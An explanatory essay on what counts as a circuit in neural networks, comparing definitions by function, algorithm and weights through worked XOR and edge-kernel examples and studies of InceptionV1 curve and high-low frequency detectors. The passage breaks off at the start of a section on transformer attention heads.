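# What Counts as a Circuit in a Neural Network: Definitions by Function and by Implementation

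## What a circuit, a function and an implementation are

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetical steps. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern those steps, adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good enough. The finished network comes with no description of how it gets its results. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work this out by examining the inside of the network. They most often look for a circuit, which is a part of the network that explains something the whole network does.

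In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a more formal definition. They represent the network's computation as a graph and define a circuit as a subgraph whose parts jointly contribute to some computation or behaviour. This leaves open how to choose the subgraph, and researchers do so in different ways. Under the weight-based definition, which dates from 2020, they start with features and the weights between them and work out the function afterwards. Under the task definition, they start with a task and look for the components responsible for it. Under the algorithm definition, they identify a circuit by the sequence of intermediate steps it carries out. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, calls "circuit" a "fairly fuzzy and poorly defined term".

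### The parts of a network

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. The result is the neuron's activation. The term "neuron" comes from a simplified model of the biological neuron that McCulloch and Pitts published in 1943, though Jurafsky and Martin (2024) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that modern practice no longer draws on the biology. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations depend on the input.

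Image networks mostly use convolution. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights to every patch of the image, so a neuron that responds to a vertical edge responds to it anywhere in the image. The neuron therefore has one activation per patch.

Most language models use an architecture called the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Its components add to this list rather than overwrite it, so at any depth the residual stream equals the token's starting representation plus everything that earlier components have added. Barez and colleagues treat this additivity as central to decomposing a transformer. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head scores other tokens for relevance and adds a mix of their information, weighted by the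 scores. Blocks of ordinary neurons, called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), then process each token's list separately.

### Features, graphs and interventions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Nanda's examples include "this part of the image contains a curve" and "this text is Python code". In the simplest case, a single neuron represents a single feature. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A feature may then correspond to a direction in the space of activations, which is a fixed pattern across many neurons. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons, so features must share neurons. Barez and colleagues use "feature" to mean the internal pattern rather than the property it represents. They also require that changing the pattern changes the network's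 behaviour. This requirement is useful because activations can contain information that the network doesn't use.

The computational graph is the network drawn as nodes and arrows. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the nodes as components "at some level of granularity", such as attention heads or single neurons, and the arrows as the flow of information. The researcher chooses the level. The same transformer can be drawn as a graph of a few dozen layers, several hundred heads or a very large number of features, and a circuit in one graph need not have a neat counterpart in another.

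Researchers find out which nodes matter by changing their activations and measuring the effect on the output. In an ablation, they remove a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. In activation patching, they save a component's activation from a run on one input and insert it into a run on a different input. If the output changes, the component carries something that the output depends on. Both methods show whether a component causes a behaviour, which *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes from the question of which algorithm connects the input to the behaviour.

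### Two networks that compute exclusive-or

An example small enough to check by hand shows how far apart those questions can be. Exclusive-or takes two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A single neuron cannot compute it, because, as Yang (2025), in *XOR, perceptron, and Multi-layer Neural Networks*, explains, a single neuron is in essence a linear classifier. Each input alone would have to push the neuron's sum above zero, and the two together would then push it higher still, just where the answer has to fall back to 0. One hidden layer removes the difficulty, and it can do so in more than one way. Here are two networks with hand-picked weights:

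- Network 1: h1 = ReLU(x + y), h2 = ReLU(x + y − 1), output = h1 − 2h2
- Network 2: h1 = ReLU(x − y), h2 = ReLU(y − x), output = h1 + h2

| x | y | Network 1: h1 | Network 1: h2 | Network 1: output | Network 2: h1 | Network 2: h2 | Network 2: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

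The two networks have the same output on every row, but their hidden values differ on some rows. In Network 1, h1 counts how many inputs are on, h2 responds only when both are on, and the output is the count minus twice h2, so the count of 2 in the last row gives an output of 0. In Network 2, h1 detects "x without y", h2 detects "y without x", and the output adds them, so neither hidden unit counts the inputs.

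Ablation shows that both networks need every hidden neuron. Setting h2 to zero changes the last row's output from 0 to 2 in Network 1 and the second row's output from 1 to 0 in Network 2. The exact errors depend on the ablation method, though. Setting h2 in Network 1 to its average over the four rows, 0.25, instead of zero gives outputs of −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, all of which are wrong.

The two networks agree only on the inputs in the table. When x = 0.5 and y = 0.5, Network 1 returns 1 and Network 2 returns 0. Whether they compute the same thing therefore depends on which inputs we choose to compare them on.

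### Two senses of "function"

The function of h2 in Network 1 can reasonably mean either its input-output behaviour or its role in the network. Its input-output behaviour is to compute "and", returning 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Its role is to cancel the count when both inputs are on. The role can change while the input-output behaviour stays the same. If we change the last weight in Network 1 from −2 to −1, the network computes ordinary "or" (0, 1, 1, 1). The neuron h2 still computes "and", but its role is now to reduce the count from 2 to 1.

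Robert Cummins gave a standard philosophical account of function as role in *Functional analysis* (1975). He argued that when we ascribe a function to something, we pick out a capacity that helps explain what a larger system can do. Roughly, a part x has the function of doing F in a system s, relative to an analysis of how s does G, if x can do F in s and the analysis adequately explains G partly by appeal to that fact. For example, the heart both pumps and makes a noise. Pumping is its function relative to an explanation of how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and waste, and no comparable explanation uses the noise. Cummins also discusses schematic diagrams in electronics, which break a device's capacities down into those of its components and show how the components connect. His account doesn't depend on a designer's intentions, so it suits a network produced by training.

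A function in this sense is always relative to a capacity of the whole. Cummins notes that on an assembly line that makes several products, a worker's skill may be irrelevant to one product and yet be his function with respect to another. A neuron could likewise have a function in one task and not in another. One objection is that anything can be "analysed" this way. The parts of the circulatory system each make a sound, and the sounds combine into a circulatory noise, so the heart would seem to have the function of contributing a throb. Cummins replies that such an analysis explains very little. He considers an analysis more valuable the simpler the parts are than the whole, the more they differ from it in kind, and the more the explanation depends on how they are organised. He accepts that how appropriate it is to speak of functions is then a matter of degree. The exclusive-or networks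 do modestly well by this standard, because their hidden neurons combine operations that a single neuron can perform into one that it cannot.

When interpretability researchers write "function", they mostly mean a component's role. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) divides the field's methods into two kinds. Reverse engineering splits the network into components and then identifies their roles, while concept-based methods start with a role and search for components that fill it. A task, by contrast, usually specifies the input-output behaviour of the whole network. Much of the confusion over whether researchers define circuits "by function" comes from using the word for both a component's role and the network's behaviour.

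### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr held that fully understanding any information-processing system requires explanations at three levels. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level concerns which representations the system uses and which steps transform them. The implementation level concerns the physical device. Marr's example was a cash register, which performs addition. It may use the algorithm of adding digits from the right and carrying, which a child with a pencil also follows, although the child and the machine share no hardware.

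*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies the scheme to language models and asks researchers to state which level a claim belongs to. The claim that a model can complete sentences grammatically is computational. The claim that it first locates the subject, then works out whether the subject is singular or plural, then picks the matching verb form is algorithmic. The claim that a particular set of neurons encodes whether the subject is singular or plural is about implementation.

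The three definitions of a circuit correspond only roughly to Marr's levels: the task definition to the computational level, the algorithm definition to the algorithmic level, and the weight-based definition to the implementation level. Circuit researchers use "task" to mean a set of inputs with expected outputs and a score, which includes nothing corresponding to Marr's "why". A search based on a task returns a list of components, which belongs to the implementation level. The weight-based definition includes features, which are representations, and Marr placed representations at the algorithmic level. Marr also used "implementation" to mean wires or nerve cells, whereas for a neural network it normally means the weights, neurons and connections, ignoring the actual chips.

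*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* places mechanistic interpretability at the algorithmic level, but *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) says that Marr's taxonomy is not universally accepted and argues that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. The exclusive-or networks support this argument. Nothing in Network 1 corresponds to a written program that the weights execute. "Count, then correct" describes what the weights do, and a reader has to decide how much detail the description should include.

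### Do the two networks contain the same circuit?

Two separate networks cannot literally share a part, so the question is whether they contain circuits of the same kind.

Under the task definition they do, because the task is exclusive-or on four inputs and every hidden neuron in both networks is necessary for it, which makes each whole network an exclusive-or circuit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives a formal definition relative to a task that shows how permissive this can be. It defines a circuit of a model on a set of inputs as a causal graph that takes those inputs, has real-valued hidden variables, and contains a path to a variable whose values match the model's outputs. The paper informally describes a circuit as the pathways the model uses, but the three conditions constrain only the result, so Network 2's graph qualifies as a circuit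 of Network 1. In practice, researchers who search for task circuits also require that the components come from the network under study and that they reproduce its behaviour when the rest is ablated, a property called faithfulness. Under these requirements, Network 2's graph is no longer a circuit of Network 1, though each network still contains its own exclusive-or circuit.

Under the weight-based definition, the two networks contain different circuits. The hidden neurons in Network 1 are a count and a "both" detector, while those in Network 2 are two one-sided detectors, and the weights that connect them also differ. Working through the table afterwards shows that both networks compute exclusive-or.

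The algorithm definition also separates the two networks, since counting and correcting is a different procedure from detecting two cases and adding. Activation patching shows the difference. If we run each network on x = 1, y = 1 but replace h2 with the value it takes on x = 0, y = 1, Network 1 returns 2, because the correction is missing, and Network 2 returns 1, because one of its detectors is now active. These experiments, called interchange interventions, are the main test of claims about algorithms. However, whether the networks run the same algorithm depends on how finely we describe the steps. Both compute two intermediate quantities and then take a weighted sum, so at that level of description their algorithms are the same.

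A third network is needed to distinguish the weight-based definition from the algorithm definition. It is Network 1 with the incoming weights of h1 doubled, so that h1 = ReLU(2x + 2y), and its outgoing weight halved, so that the output is ½h1 − 2h2. The output is unchanged for every input, and the network still counts and corrects. It is therefore the same circuit under the algorithm definition, but a different one under a strict reading of the weight-based definition, because two of the hidden connections and one output connection have new weights. A defender of the weight-based definition can sensibly reply that the features and the pattern of connections have not changed, and that a change of scale alone should not count. But then the weights alone no longer determine whether two circuits are the same.

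## Edge and curve detectors in convolutional networks

The habit of naming a neuron after what it detects comes from neuroscience. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Each cell responded to light in only a small part of the visual field, called its receptive field, and many responded strongly only to a bar or edge at a particular angle within it. Simple cells needed the edge in a particular place, while complex cells responded to the same orientation over a wider area. From these responses, Hubel and Wiesel inferred how the cells might be wired, though they had not measured the connections. A simple cell could get its preferred angle by adding up inputs from cells whose small round receptive fields lie in a row, and a complex cell could add up inputs from several simple cells.

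Many neuroscientists came to regard such cells as edge or bar detectors. In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) used a learning algorithm to build a network that works out how a surface curves from the shading in an image of it. Units in the trained network developed receptive fields very like those of the supposed edge and bar detectors in the cortex, which nobody had previously associated with shading. Someone who had recorded only these units' responses would probably have misjudged their function. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that we also need to know a neuron's projective field, meaning the later neurons it connects to. A unit's receptive field describes its input-output behaviour, but we need its projective field to understand its role. The model handles only simple geometrical surfaces, so it can't settle what any cell in the cortex does, but it does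 show that inferring a unit's role from its responses can lead to mistakes.

### How a convolution responds to an edge

In a convolutional network, the simplest edge detector is a small grid of weights called a kernel. One example is a 3×3 kernel with the rows (−1, 0, 1), (−2, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 1), applied to a 3×3 patch of an image. The neuron multiplies the brightness of each pixel by the weight in the same position and adds the nine products. ReLU then turns a negative sum into zero.

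| Patch | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical edge, bright on the right | 1 5 5 | 1 5 5 | 1 5 5 | 16 | 16 |
| Vertical edge, bright on the left | 5 1 1 | 5 1 1 | 5 1 1 | −16 | 0 |
| Horizontal edge | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 5 5 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonal edge | 1 1 1 | 1 1 5 | 1 5 5 | 12 | 12 |
| Gradual brightening | 1 3 5 | 1 3 5 | 1 3 5 | 16 | 16 |

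For the vertical edge that is bright on the right, the right-hand column adds 5 + 10 + 5 = 20 and the left-hand column subtracts 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, giving a response of 16. The response falls to 12 for a diagonal edge and 0 for a horizontal one, so the neuron has a preferred orientation and responds less as the edge turns away from it. If every row of a larger image is 1 1 1 5 5 5, the kernel's four positions along a row give 0, 16, 16 and 0, so the neuron's activations show where the edge is.

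The gradual brightening illustrates Lehky and Sejnowski's point. It contains no sharp edge, but it produces exactly the same response as one. The kernel's nine weights therefore fit two descriptions equally well. A network that outlines objects could use the kernel to find edges, and a network that judges shape from shading could use it to measure how quickly a surface brightens.

Networks trained on photographs learn kernels of this general kind without anyone designing them. The survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) compares the filters in early layers to oriented bars and edges. Researchers often call first-layer filters Gabor filters, after a mathematical function that looks like a patch of stripes fading out at its borders. They tend to come in pairs, one the negative of the other, which makes sense because the kernel above misses an edge with the bright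 side on the left. In the second layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, some neurons receive positive weights from both members of a pair, so they respond whichever side of the edge is dark. They also tolerate small shifts in the edge's position. This is close to how Hubel and Wiesel thought simple cells might feed complex ones.

### Beyond the first layer

First-layer weights are easy to interpret because they apply to pixels, so we can print a kernel as a tiny picture and look at it. In later layers, the inputs are the activations of other neurons. The neuron has a separate kernel for each neuron in the layer before, applies each kernel to that neuron's map of activations, and adds the results together with a constant:

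activation = ReLU(w₁ ∗ a₁ + w₂ ∗ a₂ + … + b)

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the earlier maps; w₁, w₂ and so on are the kernels; ∗ is convolution; and b is the constant. We learn little from a large weight in w₂ until we know what the second neuron detects.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, projected activations back to pixels. They ran an image through a trained network, picked one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and passed the result down through a "deconvnet", which approximately reverses each operation of the network. One of these operations, max pooling, keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, so the method records where each maximum came from and puts the value back there. The result is a pattern of pixels showing what in that image the activation responded to. Their figures already suggest that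 some neurons respond to curves.

Pictures like these have to be interpreted by a person. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* calls this subjectivity a major limitation, since the people judging the pictures are usually the ones who invented the method. Even a correct interpretation describes only what a unit responds to. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) removed highly selective units, which standard probing methods rank as most important, and performance fell only slightly, and only in some cases. Other units may have made up for the missing ones, but a strong and specific response is still weak evidence that the network depends on the unit.

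### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The most thorough attempt to establish what a few artificial neurons do concerns a family of curve detectors in InceptionV1. This network was trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and was not explicitly trained to detect curves. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) studied curve detectors because curves lie between features that most researchers accepted, such as edges, and features that many doubted, such as ears and faces.

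The curve detectors are in an early layer called mixed3b. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, and somewhat more strongly when the two sides of the curve differ in colour. Each of the ten responds most strongly to a different orientation. Olah and colleagues exclude from this group neurons that detect a shape containing curves, such as a circle or a spiral, and neurons that respond most strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.

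They give seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. Four concern how the neurons respond.

The first uses feature visualisation. Starting from random noise, an optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts an image to increase one neuron's activation. The procedure reliably produces curves, even when the researchers reward it for varied images. Every change to the image is there because it raised the activation, so the method gives causal evidence, which a correlation between curves and activations would not.

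The second argument uses ImageNet pictures, because an artificial image that excites a neuron as much as possible may be unlike anything in a photograph. Pictures that activate a neuron strongly contain curves at the expected angle, and those that activate it moderately contain flatter or misaligned ones. Weaker activations are harder to interpret. One of the researchers labelled more than 800 images by hand for a single neuron, which fires in about 11 per cent of cases and usually only weakly. Many of the images that activated it seemed to contain no curve. When the researchers weighted activations by size, so that rare strong responses counted for more, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's expected activation. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. They found some support for this when they traced which earlier neurons had caused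 the activation, which revealed faint curves in many of the pictures labelled "unrelated". But that tracing multiplies earlier activations by the weights, so this evidence about responses partly depends on knowing the implementation.

Photographs also mix curves with other things. Many of the pictures that most activated the neuron were of clocks, so it might be detecting clocks. The third argument therefore uses drawn curves, which the researchers could vary in orientation, curvature and background. The neurons fired only near their preferred orientations and did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. Some drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset. One weakness found in the same experiments was that barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

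The fourth argument concerns the whole family of curve detectors. When the researchers rotated an image that excited one detector, its activation fell and that of the neuron with the neighbouring orientation rose. This suggests that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing. Olah and colleagues describe the family as covering all 360 degrees, though unevenly, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. Other neurons, which the team called double curve detectors, respond to curves in two quite different orientations and partly fill the gaps.

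### Reading the curve detector from its weights

The other three arguments, which Olah and colleagues call "circuit-based", concern how the network builds and uses the curve detectors.

The curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each earlier neuron to each later one, and each weight gives the effect of the earlier neuron firing at that position. When the two neurons are tuned to similar orientations, the positive weights form an arc, surrounded by weights that are slightly negative or close to zero. Each short stretch of a large curve follows the tangent at that point, so an earlier detector of roughly the right orientation should fire there, and the later neuron adds up these matches along the arc. When the earlier neuron is tuned to the opposite orientation, the weights along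 the arc are negative, so a curve that bends the opposite way suppresses the response.

This explains some of the results from the drawn images. A straight line follows the tangent along only part of the arc, so few of the positive weights contribute. A curve at a slightly wrong angle matches better on one side than the other, and the weights between neurons with slightly different orientations are often stronger on the side where their preferred curves align. The pattern of weights rotates with each curve detector's preferred orientation. Olah and colleagues call circuits with this symmetry "equivariant".

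The fifth argument is that the weights contain a recognisable procedure for detecting curves. Olah and colleagues also found no sign in them of a second, unrelated cause of firing, though they acknowledge many smaller weights whose purpose they don't understand. The network connects the two layers through a 1×1 convolution, a ReLU and then a 5×5 convolution. To get a single readable grid, the researchers made a further approximation by multiplying the two sets of weights together and ignoring the ReLU.

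The sixth argument follows the connections forwards, as Lehky and Sejnowski had recommended. In the next layer, neurons that respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from the curve detectors and use it in the expected way. If the curve detectors had mainly fed neurons unrelated to curves, their name would have been in doubt. Triangle detectors in the same network have this problem, because they respond to triangles but later layers often seem to use them simply as detectors of several edges at once.

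For the seventh argument, the researchers rebuilt the curve detectors by setting all the weights by hand, without any training. They followed their account of how curves are assembled from lines and smaller curves. The replacement had hundreds of neurons over five layers. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, compared its curve neurons with the natural ones on drawn curves and found that the handmade neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

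Two networks can produce the same output in different ways, as the two exclusive-or networks showed. The match between the replacement and the original is better evidence that they work the same way, because the replacement's design came from the original's weights. If the researchers had misread those weights, or left out the connections that contributed most to the original's responses, the replacement would probably have failed. Its success shows that the proposed procedure is enough to produce roughly the right responses to drawn curves. It is weaker evidence about whether the omitted small weights matter for photographs.

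"Curve detector" names a function, and the four arguments about responses would support that name however the network was wired. One reason to examine the weights as well is that a test with images covers only the images someone tried, whereas the weights determine the response to every possible image. A neuron that also fired for some rare, unrelated pattern could pass all four response tests, but the connections responsible would have to be somewhere in the network. Olah and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out such responses completely, but they conclude that any other stimuli that excite the neurons must be rare or have weaker effects.

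### A feature nobody expected

High-low frequency detectors are a less obvious thing for a vision system to have than curve detectors, so it is harder to argue that the researchers found them only because they were looking for them. These neurons respond to fine texture on one side of the receptive field and smooth or slowly varying texture on the other. The team came across fifteen of them in mixed3a, the layer before mixed3b, while cataloguing the early layers of InceptionV1. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) presents the evidence under three headings: function, implementation and usage.

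The evidence for function is of the same kind as for curves. Optimised images have fine detail on one side only. The photographs that activate the neurons most strongly often show a textured object in focus against a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone or the head feathers of a hummingbird. But the neurons also fire where brushed metal meets a shiny screen on the same device, which is not an object boundary, so they are not simply boundary detectors. The synthetic tests varied both the angle of the dividing line and the ratio between the two frequencies, and each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of angles.

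More than one implementation could produce these responses. The earlier neurons might already be oriented, and the later ones might inherit that orientation. Or the earlier neurons might have no orientation, and it might come from how the later neuron's weights vary across space. The weights support the second explanation. The strongest inputs to every high-low frequency detector come from the same two groups of neurons, one that responds to fine textures in general and one that responds to coarse textures. A detector that prefers fine texture on the left has positive weights from the first group on the left and negative ones on the right, and the reverse for the second group. Within each column, the weights tend to follow the 1-2-1 proportions of the edge kernel above.

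To check that the two groups were real, the researchers factorised the weights, which means they looked for a few combinations of neurons that would reproduce most of the connections. They found two. In tests with synthetic textures, one responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, and both largely ignored orientation. The account is incomplete because at least one contributing neuron already has some spatial structure, though its weights suggest that the detectors use it mainly as another source of high-frequency information.

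The network uses these neurons mainly to find the boundaries of objects. Of the twenty neurons in mixed3b with the largest weights from the family, eight take part in some kind of boundary detection. They usually ignore which side is sharp and which is blurred. Negative weights also let a later neuron respond to regions where no boundary interrupts the object.

So the neurons' input-output behaviour is to detect a change in spatial frequency, and their role is to supply evidence of a boundary. The team had neither description when it began. Researchers who had started with a list of functions to look for would have had no reason to include this one.

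### Pruning a network down to one feature

In all these studies, people chose which connections to look at. A diagram that shows a curve detector receiving input from a few earlier neurons leaves out many others. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) introduced a way to measure how much such omissions matter. They choose one feature and a maximum number of kernels, κ, and look for the κ kernels that keep the feature's activations as close as possible to the originals. They aim to minimise the sum of |f(x) − f̂(x)| over a set of images, where f(x) is the original activation on image x and f̂(x) is the activation after pruning. They can delete kernels but not retrain the remaining ones, so any circuit they find was already in the network.

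There are far too many combinations of kernels to try them all, so Hamblin and colleagues score each kernel and keep the highest-scoring ones. To compute their preferred score, they multiply each activation the kernel produces by the gradient of the feature with respect to that activation, which is the rate at which the feature changes with the activation. The product estimates how much the feature would change if the activation dropped to zero. They then average the absolute value of this product over positions in the image.

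They tried this on four standard image networks and on a version of AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, that they had trained to use few strong connections. For each network they pruned circuits for 60 features, using 2,000 images, and measured the correlation between the original and the pruned activations. Choosing kernels by gradient-based scores worked better than keeping those with the largest weights, which makes sense because a large weight may serve some other feature. In the specially trained AlexNet, all 896 features tested kept a correlation above 0.99 with half of their kernels removed. The effect of further pruning varied between features, and some were preserved with 0.1 per cent of their kernels.

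One AlexNet feature had 12,864 kernels leading to it, but a circuit of 13 reproduced its activations with a high enough correlation for the researchers to draw the whole circuit. Its most important path detects a magenta dot right of the centre of the receptive field, whereas the feature visualisation from the full network had suggested something much more complicated. Correlation measures whether activations rise and fall together, so a circuit can correlate highly with the original feature while getting the absolute size of the activations wrong.

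The method can also find a circuit for a neuron's response to particular images. One neuron responded to both terrier faces and metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Hamblin and colleagues could preserve either response while losing much of the other, which suggests that the neuron was not detecting something the two have in common. The two circuits shared most of their first-layer kernels and diverged in later layers. As a control, they split the same images at random into two mixed sets. The resulting circuits overlapped heavily, and each preserved the response to the other set.

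A neuron that responds to concentric circles could also be split into separate circuits, even though it did not seem polysemantic. The researchers showed it quarter-circle arcs of different sizes and angles. A circuit that preserved the neuron's response to an arc at one angle also preserved its response to arcs of other sizes at that angle, but not to arcs at other angles. Circuits for two different angles shared less than a tenth of their kernels. Right-angled corners inhibited the neuron, and separate circuits carried the inhibition for corners at different angles. These connections help to explain why the neuron responds more strongly to circles than to squares, which would not be obvious from a picture of the circles that activate it most.

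Hamblin and colleagues use a feature's behaviour to choose the connections, whereas the curve detector work began with features and examined the connections between them. The pruned circuits contain only the network's own weights, but which weights they include depends on the images, the score and the number of kernels allowed.

### The missing curve detectors

The gaps in the curve detector family remained unexplained. Gorton (2024) investigated them in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a much larger set. It approximates the activations x as b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a fixed direction across many neurons, each f is the strength of that direction, and b is a constant. Training penalizes the size of the f values, which keeps most of them at zero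 for any given input. Each direction is a candidate feature, and there can be more directions than neurons.

In the part of mixed3b that contains the curve detectors, Gorton found features that closely match the known neurons and others that respond to curves in the missing orientations. The network represented those curves, but no single neuron was dedicated to them. This counts against treating the ten neurons as the whole family, and a circuit diagram with only neurons as nodes would leave out some curve features.

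The double curve detectors now looked like superposition, with two features sharing a neuron. The autoencoder split one of them mainly into two ordinary curve detectors, one for each orientation, but it also produced a third feature that still responded to both orientations. Gorton suspected a fault in the autoencoder and trained two more with a heavier penalty. In these, the double feature's maximum activation fell and those of the two single features rose. This is consistent with a fault in the autoencoder, but it also means the list of features depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

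Gorton describes the paper as a very early report and gives examples rather than a systematic survey. The evidence for the new curve detectors is also narrower than the evidence for the old ones, covering only the first three of the original seven arguments: optimised images, photographs and responses to drawn curves. It supports calling the new features curve detectors by function, but does not show whether the network builds them from tangent curves and uses them to detect circles and spirals, as it does with the ten neurons.

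## The view that a circuit is a set of features and weights

The work on curve detectors uses the definition of a circuit that Olah and colleagues give in the glossary of *Zoom In*: "A subgraph of a neural network. Nodes correspond to neurons or directions". An edge connects two nodes if they are in adjacent layers, and its weight is the weight between them in the trained network. If the nodes are directions across several neurons, the weight is n₁Wn₂ᵀ, where W holds the neuron-to-neuron weights and n₁ and n₂ give each neuron's share in the two directions. Because the definition doesn't include a task, researchers can identify a circuit before they know what it is for, as the team did with the high-low frequency detectors.

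Olah and colleagues support this definition with two claims. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks, correspond to directions, and can be studied rigorously. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which can also be studied rigorously. They call both claims speculative, along with a third, that similar circuits form in different networks. The second claim is a fairly small step from the first. If we know what two connected neurons detect, we can read a positive weight between them as a sign that the earlier feature is evidence for the later one, and a negative weight as a sign that it is evidence against it.

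Olah and colleagues also argue that circuits make interpretability falsifiable. It is hard to say anything precise about a whole network that holds for every input. But anyone who understands a circuit of a dozen neurons should be able to predict what will change when they edit one of its weights. For example, changing one weight in the first exclusive-or network from −2 to −1 turned it into an "or" network, which we could work out on paper. For small enough circuits, such predictions can be worked out mathematically. Each claim covers very little of the network, though Olah and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually be able to break claims about a model's behaviour down into claims about circuits.

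Olah and colleagues compare this programme to cell biology. Robert Hooke's microscope drawings were a qualitative result, and they still changed science. In 1839 Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form somewhat as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues use his example to defend making bold claims early. The comparison is weaker for boundaries, because a cell has a membrane, while the glossary gives no rule for where a circuit stops. Any subgraph qualifies, so the researcher has to decide which of a neuron's many connections to include.

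### A dog's head and a car

InceptionV1 has to tell more than a hundred dog breeds apart, and many of its neurons respond to parts of dogs. One four-layer circuit recognises a dog's head whichever way it faces. Three of those layers contain two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other at each step. Neurons at the end of the circuit receive positive weights from both pathways and respond to either orientation. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

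The grids of weights between these neurons also show where each part has to be. Neurons that respond to a head with a neck take input from a head detector only on the correct side. In the final step, the positive weights extend from the centre in different directions for the two orientations, so the snouts end up in the same place.

The network could have recognised dogs more crudely, by looking for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. Either method would work on most photographs of dogs, so a researcher who only recorded the final neurons might not be able to tell which one the network used. The weights show that the network treats the two orientations separately. The circuit resembles the second exclusive-or network, and Olah and colleagues note that it has "some XOR like properties". The account isn't complete, since some parts of the head also influence the later detectors directly.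 The team planned to test the account by editing the weights, but *Zoom In* reports no such test.

A circuit for cars is harder to read. In a layer called mixed4c, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, an arrangement called superposition. This can't result from a failure to separate cars from dogs, because the earlier layer had already separated them. Olah and colleagues suggest that sharing neurons frees others for more important uses, and that it works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

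A small invented example shows why this causes trouble for anyone reading weights. Suppose neuron A fires for a dog facing left, neuron B fires for a dog facing right, and both fire for a car. A later neuron computes ReLU(A + B − 1):

| Input | A | B | Later neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog facing left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog facing right | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both dogs in the same place | 1 | 1 | 1 |

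The later neuron detects cars and is wrong only in the rare case in the last row. But its weight from each dog neuron is +1, so a diagram of the neurons would suggest that dogs are evidence of cars. The formula for directions gives a better reading. The car feature is the direction (1, 1), so its weight to the later neuron is 1 + 1 = 2, which is enough to overcome the −1. Each dog feature has a weight of only 1, which is not enough.

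With real neurons, we don't know in advance which directions represent features. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections that we can't consider separately. This is the main objection to the weight-based definition, and Olah and colleagues recognised it as a major challenge from the start. They hoped that researchers could either "unfold" a trained network into pure features or train networks without polysemantic neurons.

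### Attention heads and the induction circuit

The 2020 definition also needed changes before it could apply to language models. Because a transformer's components all share the residual stream, an edge can connect layers that are far apart. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calculates the strength of such an edge by multiplying the output weights of the earlier component by the input weights of the later one, and calls the product a virtual weight.

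They studied small transformers with one or two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Each head does two things, which they describe with separate sets of weights:

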